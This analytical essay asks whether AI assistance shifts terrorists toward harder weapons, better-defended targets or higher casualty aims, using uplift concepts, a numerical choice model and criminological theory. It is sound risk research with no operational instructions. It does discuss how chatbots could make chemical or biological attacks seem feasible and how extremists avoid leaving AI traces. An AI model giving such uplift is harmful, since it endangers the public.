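# Whether AI assistance changes attackers' choice of weapons, targets and casualty aims

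## The question and the terms it needs

Most terrorist attackers use guns, knives, vehicles or simple bombs, and few of them try to kill very large numbers of people. AI developers and outside researchers now test whether chatbots and other AI systems could help such people cause more harm. The tests usually assume an attacker who already wants something specific, such as a biological weapon, and measure how much AI increases the chance of success. They rarely examine whether the help would change what the attacker wants to do.

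AI can help an attacker without changing the attack he chooses. A man who has decided to bomb a market might use a chatbot to find a flaw in his plan. He would still carry out the bombing he had in mind, with a better chance of success. Another man might intend to stab people at a railway station, but plan a chemical attack there instead because weeks with a chatbot have led him to believe he could manage one.

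In real cases, it is harder to tell whether AI changed an attacker's choices or only helped carry them out. In May 2026 Indian investigators filed a charge sheet over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (Byman and Subrahmanian, 2026), a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites an allegation from the charge sheet that the main accused reportedly used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket bomb. He may have already planned to use a rocket and wanted help making it, or he may have chosen a rocket because a chatbot made one look manageable. The allegation fits both explanations equally well. *Tell me how to make a bomb*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, describes a Montreal teenager whom police arrested in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the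 teenager may have used AI in the planning, but have released few other details.

### Uplift, intent and perceived feasibility

Uplift is the increase in what a person or group can do with AI, compared with what they could do with other available sources. A chatbot that repeats what a library book already explains gives no uplift. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses much the same idea and notes that companies worry only about "significant," "meaningful" or "material" uplift, which leaves a lot to judgement. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) defines uplift more mechanically. It ranks computer attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical background to a well-resourced state, and counts as uplift any help that gives an attacker the ability of a higher tier.

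On either definition, uplift is a change in capability, which is what someone can do with the skill, money, equipment, helpers and time they have. Intent is what an attacker wants to do: which weapon to use, which target to attack and how many casualties to cause. Intent is narrower than motive, because a grievance or an ideology can stay the same for years while the resulting plan changes several times.

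Definitions of AI misuse tend to start from the user's intent. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm, so the user already wants to do harm before the first prompt. The paper's list of questions for analysts includes what an attacker would do with a model's capabilities, so it allows for an attacker changing plans.

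Attackers act on beliefs about their own capability, and those beliefs can be wrong. Perceived feasibility is how likely an attacker believes an attack is to succeed. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, borrow the vocabulary of affordances from psychology and design. An affordance is an action that a tool makes possible for its user. It is hidden if the user does not notice it, while a false affordance is an action the user wrongly believes the tool makes possible.

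Both kinds of error are relevant to AI. A model could be capable of giving real help with a difficult attack but change nobody's plans because nobody thinks to ask. A chatbot's fluent, confident but wrong answers could also persuade a man that he can make a weapon that is beyond his ability. If he gives up a stabbing that would probably have succeeded to work on that weapon, his ambition has risen but the danger may have fallen, because he will probably fail.

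A shift in ambition is a move to a harder weapon, a better-defended or larger target, or more intended casualties, caused by a change in how feasible the attack seems to the attacker. If someone turns to a harder weapon because a recruiter demanded it or because their hatred deepened, their intent has changed for another reason, and the move is not a shift in ambition in this sense.

### Weapon, target and casualties

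People often describe attackers as becoming "more ambitious", which can refer to three separate choices. The first is the weapon, where the main distinction is between conventional weapons (firearms, blades, vehicles, incendiaries and explosives) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The second is the target, which may be an open street or a guarded building. The third is how many people the attacker hopes to kill or injure. A mass-casualty attack is one meant to kill or injure many people, though sources use different thresholds.

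An attacker's weapon, target and casualty aim can vary independently. Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth, and had talked the plan over with a chatbot "girlfriend". His weapon was primitive and he sought one death, but he had picked one of the best-protected people in Britain. Byman and Subrahmanian point out that the September 11 hijackers combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack, and needed no exotic weapon to kill thousands. Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, in *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, rate a cyber adversary's capability, intent and targeting separately, and observe that many adversaries show a mixture of levels.

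AI may not affect attackers' choice of weapons, targets and casualty aims equally. Public concern centres on weapons, especially biological ones, but one of the most obvious ways a chatbot can help an attacker is by researching places and people, which bears on the choice of target. Glazzard and colleagues think a group planning to attack a well-protected site could get more and better information, faster, from a language model than from static web pages, though they consider this a gain in efficiency, not a new ability. Few studies have examined this. They cite a systematic review of AI and terrorism in which only one of 28 studies dealt with what terrorists gain from easier access to information, and it did so in passing.

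### The fixed-intent profile

Risk assessments usually describe the attacker in advance. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collects the descriptions of attackers in the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert", OpenAI's to "novice" actors with a basic technical background, and Meta's to small cells of low or moderate skill. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia do not describe the attacker. Magic, which builds coding models, gives the most exact description. Its attacker is a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power, who has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. This description fixes the target before the assessment begins and leaves only the chance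 of success to be assessed.

Zhang wants developers to replace loose labels like "low-skilled" with six graded attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. All six are capacities, and motive appears only in the prose that accompanies the grades. One sample profile is a "radicalized graduate researcher" in microbiology who works alone, has access to a university laboratory and has already pursued a harmful objective for months.

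Such a description is a fixed-intent profile. It sets the attacker's skill, resources and aims in advance and lets AI change only the chance of success. The table gives four simplified examples, which draw on the developers' policies, Zhang's sample and the seven-tier ranking of computer attackers.

| Attacker | Skill and resources | Aim | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Basic technical education, public tools, little money | Build a known biological or chemical weapon | AI may raise it |
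| Skilled individual | Graduate training, university laboratory, under $1,000, one to six months | Build a known biological or chemical weapon | AI may raise it |
| Group | Small team with some expertise and moderate funds | Cause mass casualties with such a weapon | AI may raise it |
| State | Expert staff, own facilities, $10 million or more and years per operation | Break into critical infrastructure | AI may raise it |

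AI can change only the last cell in each row. Researchers have a decent reason to hold the attacker's aim fixed, since they can measure whether a chatbot helps novices do better at a laboratory task but have no comparable way to measure how it would change what a person wants. Still, fixing the aim can understate the danger, because it leaves out the man who would use a knife today and might think of something worse tomorrow. It can also overstate the danger if hardly any real novices want a biological weapon.

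At one point Zhang nearly relaxes the assumption, remarking that an attacker's organisation limits how ambitious its operations can be. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to help small actors do tasks that once needed larger organisations. If both are right, AI raises that limit, and the entries in the aim column should be able to change too.

The US standards agency NIST already has a term for attackers who change their intent or targeting when an attack becomes harder. Its glossary entry *Threat Shifting* covers adversaries who change some part of either to avoid safeguards they have noticed. The opposite case would be an attacker who changes aims because an attack has become easier.

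Writers on AI have also long expected it to change the kinds of attack that occur. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that existing threats would expand, new ones would appear, and typical attacks would become more effective and more finely targeted. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) likewise allows for attacks that were infeasible before AI and for a broader base of attackers. But it treats goals as part of an attacker's profile, and says harm is greatest where a capability appeals to someone who is both very able and set on causing a lot of damage. A forecast like this can include new kinds of attack without assuming that any attacker's goals have changed.

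### Why attackers use simple weapons

Whether attackers' aims would change depends a good deal on why they are modest now. The preference explanation is that attackers use simple weapons because these serve their aims. Byman and Subrahmanian argue that a shooting or a vehicle attack already produces fear, publicity and political division. Even a group as violent as the Islamic State has supporters, and would not want an epidemic to infect many of them. Talibova and Wayne (2017), in *Do the Means Match the Ends?*, similarly hypothesise that a group's attacks depend on the scope of its goals. They expect groups with limited goals to inflict persistent pain until a government concedes, and groups with maximal goals to choose other methods and targets.

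The constraint explanation holds that attackers use simple weapons because harder ones are out of reach. Glazzard and colleagues attribute the rarity of chemical, biological and radiological attacks largely to the difficulty of making and using the weapons. They cite al-Qaeda, which put significant resources into such weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to show a serious operational capability. Semmelbeck's dissertation at the University of Mannheim bases its account of terrorist threat on ability and assumes that every active group is willing to attack, so the fixed-intent assumption also appears within terrorism research.

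If preference is the better explanation, most attackers don't want a chatbot's help with a difficult weapon. They will use AI for propaganda, translation or scouting, and keep using guns. If constraint is the better explanation, some attackers should move to harder weapons once AI removes the obstacle that was actually stopping them. That obstacle may not be missing information. Byman and Subrahmanian list stress, inexperience, poor tradecraft, materials and laboratory skill among the things that defeat attackers, and even a very good chatbot would leave many of these problems in place. So someone who believes entirely in constraint could still expect no change for now, and then a rather sudden one when the last obstacle is removed.

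Some evidence supports both explanations. Koehler-Derrick and Milton (2017), in *Choose Your Weapon*, compared the use of guns and bombs across more than 350 terrorist organisations. They reasoned that firearms expose the shooter to more risk, so groups with few recruits should avoid them, while groups that want to keep social order need them. They found that goals and size both mattered, but militias and groups with transnational goals did not fit the theory. Because the study covers a choice between two familiar weapons, it offers only indirect evidence about the move to a much harder one.

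Authors often blur the two explanations by saying that terrorists prefer weapons that are cheap, easy and reliable. Cheapness and reliability are part of how hard a weapon is to use, not matters of taste, and AI could change them. Better technical help weakens a group's reason for avoiding pathogens if the reason is that experiments tend to fail and expose members to the police, but not if it is that an epidemic would kill the group's own supporters. Byman and Subrahmanian give reasons of both sorts, and how far their forecast can be trusted depends on which sort matters more.

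### Four answers

One answer is that attackers' aims stay stable and AI changes little. Glazzard and colleagues come closest to this view. They expect terrorist groups to keep using whatever is available, cheap and easy, and they find little evidence that AI significantly improves these groups' ability to carry out attacks.

A less dismissive answer is that AI improves the same simple attacks. Byman and Subrahmanian expect low-level attackers to become modestly more competent, which could still lead to more deaths, but they don't expect a dramatic increase in sophisticated attacks.

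It is also possible that many attackers become more ambitious when more becomes feasible. This view seems to have no prominent defender in writing on terrorism. The closest idea is "target uplift" in cybercrime, which *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses to mean the extent to which AI lets someone who used to attack small victims go after larger, richer and possibly better-defended ones.

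Finally, making attacks more feasible may raise ambition in only a small minority of attackers. The most likely members are the nihilistic individuals and cults Byman and Subrahmanian describe, who want mass death more than political change and have no supporters to lose.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described a member of that minority. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* quotes an essay in which he warns that AI will give a "disturbed loner" who wants to kill, but lacks the skill or discipline, the ability of a virologist with a doctorate. The loner, too, already wants to kill before he uses AI. AI might change his choice of weapon, and perhaps how many people he aims to kill.

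Amodei also considers the best objection to be that models may be useful in principle, but bad actors show little propensity to use them because most of them are disturbed and behave irrationally. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a commentary on the essay, Zvi agrees that people who seriously try are rare and usually bad at it. He does not find this very comforting, because the damage from such attacks follows a power law, in which a few events cause most of the harm, so the first competent attempt could be a catastrophe.

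## Theories of how attackers choose, and what easier attacks would change

Whether AI moves Amodei's disturbed loner from a gun to a pathogen depends on how he compares the two and which part of that comparison AI changes. A simple model from economics helps by separating what an attacker wants from what he thinks he can do. Criminologists, political scientists and psychologists have written about each of the model's terms, though mostly without considering AI.

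### A model of the choice

Suppose an attacker gives every attack he has thought of a score:

score = p × v(h) − c

The first term, p, is the attacker's perceived chance of success. The harm a successful attack would do is h, and v(h) is the value he places on that harm. This value depends on his aims as well as the number of deaths, so a man who hates a particular politician may place great value on that one death and little on the deaths of a hundred strangers. The last term, c, is everything he gives up or risks by trying, whether or not the attack works, including money, months of effort, physical danger and possible arrest. He chooses the attack with the highest score, and if every attack scores below zero he does nothing.

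Suppose an attacker is considering a stabbing. He gives it a 0.7 chance of success, values the result at 10 and puts the downsides at 2, so it scores 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. He would value a successful biological attack at 100, but he gives it only a 0.02 chance of success and puts the downsides at 15, so it scores 0.02 × 100 − 15 = −13. He plans the stabbing even though he would value a successful biological attack ten times as highly, so his plan makes his aims look more modest than they are.

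The table shows what happens to the scores as AI changes different terms.

| Attack | p | v(h) | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no AI | 0.7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Hard, no AI | 0.02 | 100 | 15 | −13 |
| Hard, some help from AI | 0.1 | 100 | 8 | 2 |
| Hard, more help from AI | 0.25 | 100 | 8 | 17 |
| Hard, certain to work, extra deaths worth little | 1 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Simple, with help from AI | 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 7 |

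With some help, the biological attack seems five times as likely to succeed as before, but he still rejects it because it scores 2 points and the stabbing scores 5. With more help it scores 17 and he chooses it. He switches once he puts its chance of success, p, above 0.13, the point where its score of 100p − 8 equals the stabbing's 5. Extra help has no visible effect until p passes that point, when his weapon and the number of deaths he seeks change together. A researcher who found that AI had not yet changed attackers' choices therefore could not safely conclude that it never would.

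The switching point is the sum of the best alternative's score and the hard attack's cost, divided by the hard attack's value. Cost therefore matters separately from the chance of success. If AI had left the cost at 15, the switching point would have been 0.20. An attacker who already put his chance of success at 0.15 could change weapons because AI saved him time and money, even if his confidence did not rise.

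An attacker who gains little from extra deaths stays with the stabbing. If he values the biological attack at 12 instead of 100, it scores only 4 even when success is certain. He fits the preference explanation, while the man who values the biological attack at 100 fits the constraint explanation. Without AI, both plan a stabbing, so we can't tell from their plans alone which explanation is right.

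AI may also improve the simple attack. If it raises the stabbing's chance of success to 0.9, the stabbing scores 7 and the switching point for the biological attack rises from 0.13 to 0.15. An attacker who put his chance of success with the biological weapon at 0.14 would have switched before but now would not. Even a stabbing that was certain to succeed and cost nothing would score only 10, which would raise the switching point to 0.18. For an attacker who values mass death this highly, better help with the stabbing therefore delays the switch only slightly. The delay would be longer if AI also made the stabbing deadlier, because he would then value it more.

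AI could also bring in new attackers. Someone who values the stabbing at 2.5 scores it at −0.25 and does not attack. If his chance of success rises to 0.9, the score becomes 0.25 and he attacks. He is a new danger even though he has not chosen a harder weapon, and a profile that begins with a committed attacker leaves him out.

### What makes a weapon attractive

The criminologists Graeme Newman and Ronald Clarke propose nine properties that attackers look for in a weapon, under the acronym MURDEROUS: multipurpose, undetectable, removable (meaning portable), destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe for its user. The list comes from *Policing Terrorism* (2008), a guide for police chiefs from the US Justice Department's COPS Office.

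Most of the list fits into the choice model. Destructiveness and enjoyment add to the value of an attack, while reliability and concealment raise its chance of success. Difficulty in obtaining, carrying or using a weapon counts against it, as does the risk that it may kill its owner. Some attackers like guns, and an assistant that made another weapon easier to obtain or use would not make it more enjoyable.

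Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons rate poorly on the list. Newman and Clarke consider them unpredictable, hard to get, complicated to make and use, and sometimes difficult to move and hide. They add that these weapons might harm the attackers' own sympathisers, and that many groups don't want destruction on that scale. Environmental extremists, for instance, prefer small attacks on chosen targets. AI could plausibly make a weapon less complicated to make and use, and perhaps more reliable. It would help much less with getting materials, and it would not reduce a group's reluctance to harm its sympathisers.

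The guide's example of portable anti-aircraft missiles shows how hard it is to separate these reasons. Manufacturers had made an estimated 700,000 of them since the 1970s. Older ones reportedly sold for as little as a few hundred dollars, and many were thought to be in the hands of groups hostile to the United States. Yet by 2008 nobody seemed to have used one against an American airliner. Newman and Clarke conclude that terrorists will keep to guns and explosives except in unusual circumstances. They may be right, but they also write that groups rarely use complicated weapons that demand expertise, and that attacks with such weapons often fail. Better instruction might therefore matter for a weapon like this, which is cheap to buy but hard to use well.

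Newman and Clarke expect attackers to avoid unfamiliar weapons unless nothing else will accomplish the mission. Their example is the September 11 attacks, in which the plotters kept the World Trade Center as their target but changed the weapon after a truck bomb had failed to destroy it. Newman and Clarke can only guess why the plotters did not choose an easier building, but they suggest that the World Trade Center's unique symbolic status and the time already spent studying it played a part. An attacker like that chooses the target first, so easier access to a new weapon matters only if familiar weapons will not work against that target. They add that a target's vulnerability ultimately depends on how secure attackers think it is, which is why p in the model is a belief.

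Newman and Clarke say they tried to think like terrorists when they drew up the nine properties. They did not derive the list from data, and they expect research to refine it. The list also doesn't weight the properties, and an attacker might pass over a weapon with seven of them for one that is merely very easy to obtain.

### Which technologies violent groups adopt

Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, asks which technologies violent groups will adopt. Four scholars discuss her book *Power to the People* and its theory of "lethal empowerment" in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021). According to the theory, the technologies that spread to violent groups are accessible, cheap, simple to use, easy to carry and hide, and useful for several purposes. They are usually a little behind the leading edge, because technologies at that stage are already on sale and work.

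Cronin distinguishes closed from open technological revolutions. Governments and scientific elites control access to the technology in a closed revolution, such as the development of nuclear weapons, while in an open one anybody can buy the technology, alter it and find new uses for it. Her main historical case is dynamite. Alfred Nobel meant it for industry, and armies found it too unstable for their artillery. Governments hesitated to restrict it because railway and mining companies wanted it, and imitators produced as many as 125 varieties. Russian and Irish revolutionaries and the anarchist movement then adopted it.

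Cronin's *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* comes closest in the literature to a general theory of how technology changes intent. She credits dynamite and the mass-market newspaper together with the birth of modern terrorism. She accepts that most attackers still use familiar tools, but believes that open innovation is again "gradually affecting what they decide to do, and why". She expects changes in how people mobilise for violence, how far they can reach and how they combine complex systems, tasks that once needed a national army. All three changes could happen without attackers wanting to kill more people.

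Her evidence on how weapons spread is better than her evidence on how attackers choose. She cites figures showing that rebels won 34.9 percent of their wars between 1900 and 1949 and 55 percent after 1950, but cautions that the Kalashnikov rifle was only one reason for the increase. These victory rates don't show whether easier access to rifles led anyone to fight for larger aims.

Cronin's choice of cases is another difficulty. Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers, wonders why the book examines dynamite and the Kalashnikov and not other small arms, but calls this "merely a quibble". It is more serious for the question of intent, because violent people adopted both weapons in huge numbers. The two cases therefore can't show how often such people ignore a weapon that meets the same criteria, as they seem to have done with the anti-aircraft missiles. Another reviewer, Jennifer Spindel, notes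 Cronin's own warning that a technology does not imply a particular strategy, and thinks the book sometimes loses focus on the social and political context in its later parts.

By Cronin's criteria, attackers should adopt chatbots quickly, because chatbots are cheap, simple, widely available and useful for many things. A biological weapon meets none of these criteria, even if a chatbot helps with it. The weapons most likely to benefit from AI are those that already come close to meeting the criteria, such as small drones. *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, by Broekaert and Clarke, applies Cronin's theory to the 2025 New Year's Day attack in New Orleans. The attacker used new technology to prepare a familiar kind of attack. He scouted the area with smart glasses and rented an electric truck, which he then drove into a crowd.

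Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, also expects the larger change to come through precise attacks. He once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups and discloses a commercial interest as a founder of a company that sells safety services to AI developers. He argues that AI will reshuffle human choices about political violence. Because terrorism usually relies on limited violence with an outsized political effect, he expects small groups to gain most from being able to strike chosen victims from a distance. In the choice model, such an attack can have a high v(h) while h stays low. An attacker could then move to a better-defended target without wanting to kill more people, and anyone who tracked only casualties would miss the change.

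### What attackers notice in a tool

The theories so far start with an attacker who already has a list of possible attacks. Affordance theory deals with how an attack gets onto that list. The psychologist James Gibson first applied the idea to animals and their surroundings. For an animal, a tree can be food, a lookout or an escape from a predator. Terrorism scholars apply the idea to tools that nobody designed for violence. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA found a violent use for a cheap Swiss timer meant to remind motorists that their parking was about to run out.

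Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin use this theory in their May 2026 article to judge whether generative AI gives terrorists a step change in capability. They group Clarke and Newman's nine properties and ten similar ones from Cronin under three headings. Capability covers what a technology can do and what users think it can do. Availability is how easily they can exploit it. Effect is what the technology achieves, both physically and psychologically. The psychological effect matters to terrorists because they are trying to change perceptions.

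On capability, they find that AI clearly makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient. They find much less gain in new methods of attack, where the literature has many scenarios but little evidence of a workable path from a prompt to a weapon. They argue that terrorists do experiment, but rarely at the frontier of knowledge, and that they mostly find new uses for ordinary things.

Language models are cheap, easy to use and widely available, but access is uneven. In 2025 only 13 percent of people in Chad and fewer than 20 percent in Mozambique had internet access, and both countries face severe terrorist threats. The paper argues that more propaganda is unlikely to bring in many more recruits, since people resist persuasion and everyone else is producing more material too. Some movements may also lose authority by relying on a machine, especially those that prize canonical religious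 sources.

Glazzard and colleagues also argue from history that terrorists have adopted communication technology early, from newspapers to television to social media, but have kept to what is cheap and at hand for attacks. While political leaders were warning of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and cyberweapons, actual terrorists were turning to knives and vehicles. Glazzard and colleagues think exaggerated warnings do harm by diverting money and attention from likelier threats. Such warnings can also reinforce themselves until governments act on speculation. As an example, they cite the part that fear of weapons of mass destruction played in the case for invading Iraq in 2003.

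In terms of the choice model, the article's position is that AI makes simple attacks easier but hardly raises p for attacks with difficult weapons, so the ranking stays the same. This is a reasonable reading of the cases so far but a less secure forecast, because it rests partly on the constraint explanation, and the article does little to show that most groups would refuse those weapons if they became easy to use.

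Its own theory also suggests that AI could change attackers' plans without making them more capable. An attack that a person has never considered has no score, but a chatbot could add it to the list by mentioning it in answer to a vague question about how to hurt a lot of people. Affordance theorists would say that a hidden affordance had become visible. Nobody has measured how often this happens to people with violent aims.

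### When AI only seems to help

With a false affordance, the help is imaginary. It affects the attacker's choice just as real help would, since p is his belief, but whether the help is real matters a great deal to his victims.

Suppose the stabbing in the earlier example would kill 5 people if it succeeded, and the biological attack would kill 100. Suppose also that the attacker correctly puts his chance of success with the knife at 0.7, so the stabbing would kill 3.5 people on average. A chatbot convinces him that his chance with the biological weapon is 0.25, and he switches, but the real chance is still 0.02. The biological attack would therefore kill 2 people on average. Because of his error, he now aims to kill 100 people instead of 5, but the expected number of deaths has fallen. If the real chance were above 0.035, switching would increase the expected deaths, even if he still greatly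 overestimated his chance of success.

The stabbing would usually kill a few people, while the biological attack would usually kill nobody but occasionally kill a hundred. A government may reasonably fear the biological attack more because of that possibility, even when it would kill fewer people on average.

There is good reason to expect false confidence about hard weapons in particular. Broekaert and Clarke draw on work that distinguishes explicit knowledge, the kind a manual contains, from tacit knowledge, which people get only through practice. The Islamic State built increasingly lethal vehicle bombs by trial and error, but their quality fell towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had died. Any written knowledge they left was not enough to maintain the quality. A language model mostly provides explicit knowledge, and a novice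 can't easily tell what a fluent explanation leaves out.

How long the mistake lasts depends on feedback. Someone who asks for computer code can run it and see within seconds that it fails, while someone preparing an unfamiliar weapon may learn little until late in the work, if at all. Meanwhile he is not carrying out the stabbing, and the police have more time to find him. He may also give up on the new weapon and go back to the knife, so some attacks that seem to have been prevented would only be delayed.

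When attackers are too pessimistic, p stays low, so they may keep their old plans even when an AI system could help them. One widely reported success could then correct many people's beliefs at once.

### Whether feeling capable strengthens intent

In the choice model, an attacker's confidence affects which attack he picks but doesn't change v(h). Psychologists make a stronger claim, that feeling able to do something helps create the intention to do it. The best-known version is the theory of planned behaviour, which Icek Ajzen began developing in the 1980s.

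*Perceived Behavioral Control Moderating Effects in the Theory of Planned Behavior* (Hagger, Ajzen and colleagues, 2022) describes intention as the immediate cause of a deliberate action, with three kinds of belief feeding into it. Beliefs about consequences form a person's attitude to the action. Beliefs about what other people expect and do create social pressure for or against it. Beliefs about what would help or hinder the action produce perceived behavioural control, the sense of being able to carry it out. Perceived control is close to perceived feasibility, though an attacker can feel fully in control of his own part and still doubt that the attack will succeed.

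Ajzen at first proposed that perceived control only strengthens the effect of attitude and social pressure, so that someone who already favoured an action would be likelier to intend it if it seemed possible. As Hagger and colleagues put it, people are unlikely to intend something merely because they can do it. Later versions of the theory treat control as a separate cause of intention. On the original version, a chatbot that makes mass killing seem feasible affects only people who already find the idea attractive, whereas on the later one it could strengthen anyone's intention a little.

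Experiments support a causal effect of confidence on intentions and behaviour, at least for health. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions* (2016) combines 204 experimental tests in which researchers succeeded in changing one of these beliefs and then compared the participants with a control group. Raising people's confidence that they could do something increased their intention to do it by 0.51 standard deviations and their behaviour by 0.47, enough to move an average person to about the 69th percentile. *How Effective are Behavior Change Interventions*, a meta-analysis of 123 interventions based on Ajzen's theory, found a similar average effect on behaviour, 0.50, but it can't isolate the effect of confidence because the interventions were built on the whole theory.

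Most of those people were trying to do something respectable, like exercising or eating better. There is less evidence on crime. *Intention to hack?* applied the theory to criminal hacking among 3,985 young people, about one in six of whom had hacked before. Its statistical model accounted for 38.8 percent of the variation in intention to hack, and perceived control was a significant predictor, along with attitudes and the views of family and friends. But young people who have already hacked something will feel more able to hack, so the link may partly reflect hacking's effect on confidence. Hacking also lets people start small and improve, which few serious forms of violence do.

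The closest study of violence is *Conspiracy Mentality, Self‑Efficacy, Self‑Control, Legal Cynicism, and Violent Extremist Intentions* (Iliș and Golu, 2025), a survey of 677 Romanian adults. It found almost no correlation (about 0.01) between general self-efficacy and willingness to support illegal or violent acts for a cause. Contempt for the law and poor self-control were far better predictors, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.46. This counts against the idea that confident people are drawn to violence. It is much weaker evidence about chatbots, because the questionnaire measured confidence in handling difficult tasks generally, and someone who lacks that confidence may still believe he can make a particular weapon.

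Hagger and colleagues tested Ajzen's original version directly, using 39 datasets on health behaviour with 13,121 participants in total. Perceived control made people more likely to act on an intention they already had, but it did not strengthen the link between favouring an action and intending it. The second result fits poorly with the choice model, where p multiplies v(h), so a rise in confidence should matter more to someone who values the harm more. However, most people approve of healthy behaviour, which makes it hard to detect an effect that depends on the difference between approval and disapproval. Attitudes to mass murder also vary, but nearly everyone disapproves of it.

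Intentions also only partly predict what people do. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, report an average correlation of 0.42 between intention and later behaviour across 465 studies, so intention accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in behaviour. In experiments, medium-sized changes in intention produce only small changes in behaviour. If a chatbot did persuade people to intend worse attacks, many would still never attempt one.

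Some psychologists have argued that the theory should be retired, partly because beliefs often predict behaviour beyond their effect on intention. Ajzen (2015) disagreed in *The theory of planned behaviour is alive and well*. For AI and violence, the theory's most troublesome assumption is that people judge their abilities fairly accurately. Researchers make this assumption for convenience, because actual control is hard to measure and they usually measure perceived control instead. An attacker with a false affordance misjudges his abilities, so his intention may grow while his ability stays the same. Studies of people who know roughly whether they can go for a run can't show how he would behave.

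### Attackers who do not calculate

One objection to describing murderers with a formula is that many are angry, disturbed or impulsive and don't calculate probabilities. The Romanian survey gives this objection some support, since poor self-control predicted violent intentions much better than conspiracy beliefs did. Amodei took this objection more seriously than any other.

But the formula can apply to attackers who never think in its terms, as long as they are responsive, meaning that they choose an attack more often when it seems more feasible. A man who drops a plan because he is stuck is responsive, and so is a group that copies whatever worked for others. *Male youth perceptions of violent extremism* asked 57 young men about the benefits and drawbacks of joining a violent group, and they named significantly more drawbacks than benefits. This shows only that ordinary young men can weigh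 such things when asked, and attackers may weigh them differently or hardly at all.

Economists often allow for poor calculation by adding noise to the scores. One common version gives the chance of choosing the hard attack as

1 / (1 + e^(−D/n))

where D is the hard attack's score minus the simple one's, and n is the amount of noise. With no noise the attacker always takes the higher score. With a huge amount he might as well toss a coin. Setting n at 5 in the earlier example, he chooses the biological attack about 3 percent of the time without AI, 35 percent with some help and 92 percent with more.

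An attacker who compares the plans precisely sticks to his stabbing until p reaches 0.13. An erratic attacker may switch well before that, because he sometimes misjudges which plan is better. Across many erratic attackers, the shift in ambition would still occur, but it would begin earlier and look gradual. Irrationality protects the public only if it makes people indifferent to feasibility or stops them from finishing what they start.

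The second of these is quite likely for impulsive attackers. A hard weapon demands months of dull and careful work, which is especially hard for a person with little self-control. He may start the more ambitious plan and drop it within days. AI could make the work easier to sustain, for Amodei's loner among others, by breaking it up and giving him something to talk to as he works. The studies of planned behaviour don't settle whether an assistant can help someone persist, which is a different question from whether it can give him information.

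### Restraints that AI leaves in place

Attackers avoid hard weapons partly for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. Groups that depend on a population for money, shelter and recruits have to consider what those people will tolerate. Fishman observes that many of them calibrate their violence, and the COPS Office guide warns that using weapons of mass destruction could lose a group its sympathisers. In the choice model, disapproval reduces v(h). If it lowers the value of the biological attack by 88 points, from 100 to 12, the group refuses the weapon even if it is sure to work. This restraint doesn't apply to a lone actor with no followers, unless he cares how some imagined audience will remember him.

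Beliefs can also restrict the choice of tools. Broekaert and Clarke report that Islamic State supporters argued in 2024 about whether they could use AI that "disbelievers" had trained. The supporters kept using it, so the restraint was weak. Broekaert and Clarke also find that jihadists generally regard technology as morally neutral whoever made it, whereas racially motivated extremists distrust technology companies and prefer to develop their own tools.

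Fear of failure is harder to overcome. The basic model treats a failed attack as worth nothing, but failure can humiliate an attacker, waste his one chance or lead the police to the rest of his group. Suppose failure with the biological weapon deducts a further 20 points, and a failed stabbing loses nothing extra. At p = 0.25 the biological attack then scores 25 − 15 − 8 = 2, and he chooses the knife again. The value of p at which he would switch to the biological weapon rises from 0.13 to 0.275. An attacker who dreads failure needs much more help before he changes his plan, and he may also be less willing to trust a chatbot's assurances. The effect would be weaker for someone who expects even a botched chemical attack to make him famous.

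AI assistance can make a plot easier or harder to keep secret. An assistant can replace a human expert who might have informed on the plot, but it may also leave a record of the plan on a company's computers. Glazzard and colleagues note that using AI could give the authorities advance warning or evidence, and a pro-Islamic State technology outlet was worried enough in August 2023 to publish advice on using ChatGPT safely. If that worry adds 6 points to the cost of the biological attack, most of AI's saving disappears and the switching point rises from 0.13 to 0.19. Fishman expects militants to favour open models, which they can run on their own machines, where no company can see their questions. They would leave fewer traces, but they would still have to obtain materials, find somewhere to work and keep the plan quiet for months.

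## What records of past attacks show about weapons and casualties

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks are very rare, which suggests that attackers do not often overcome these obstacles. The largest public record of terrorist attacks is the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which START, a research consortium led by the University of Maryland, compiles mainly from media reports. It covers more than 200,000 attacks since 1970 and lists the date, place, weapon, target and casualties of each, as well as the perpetrator if known.

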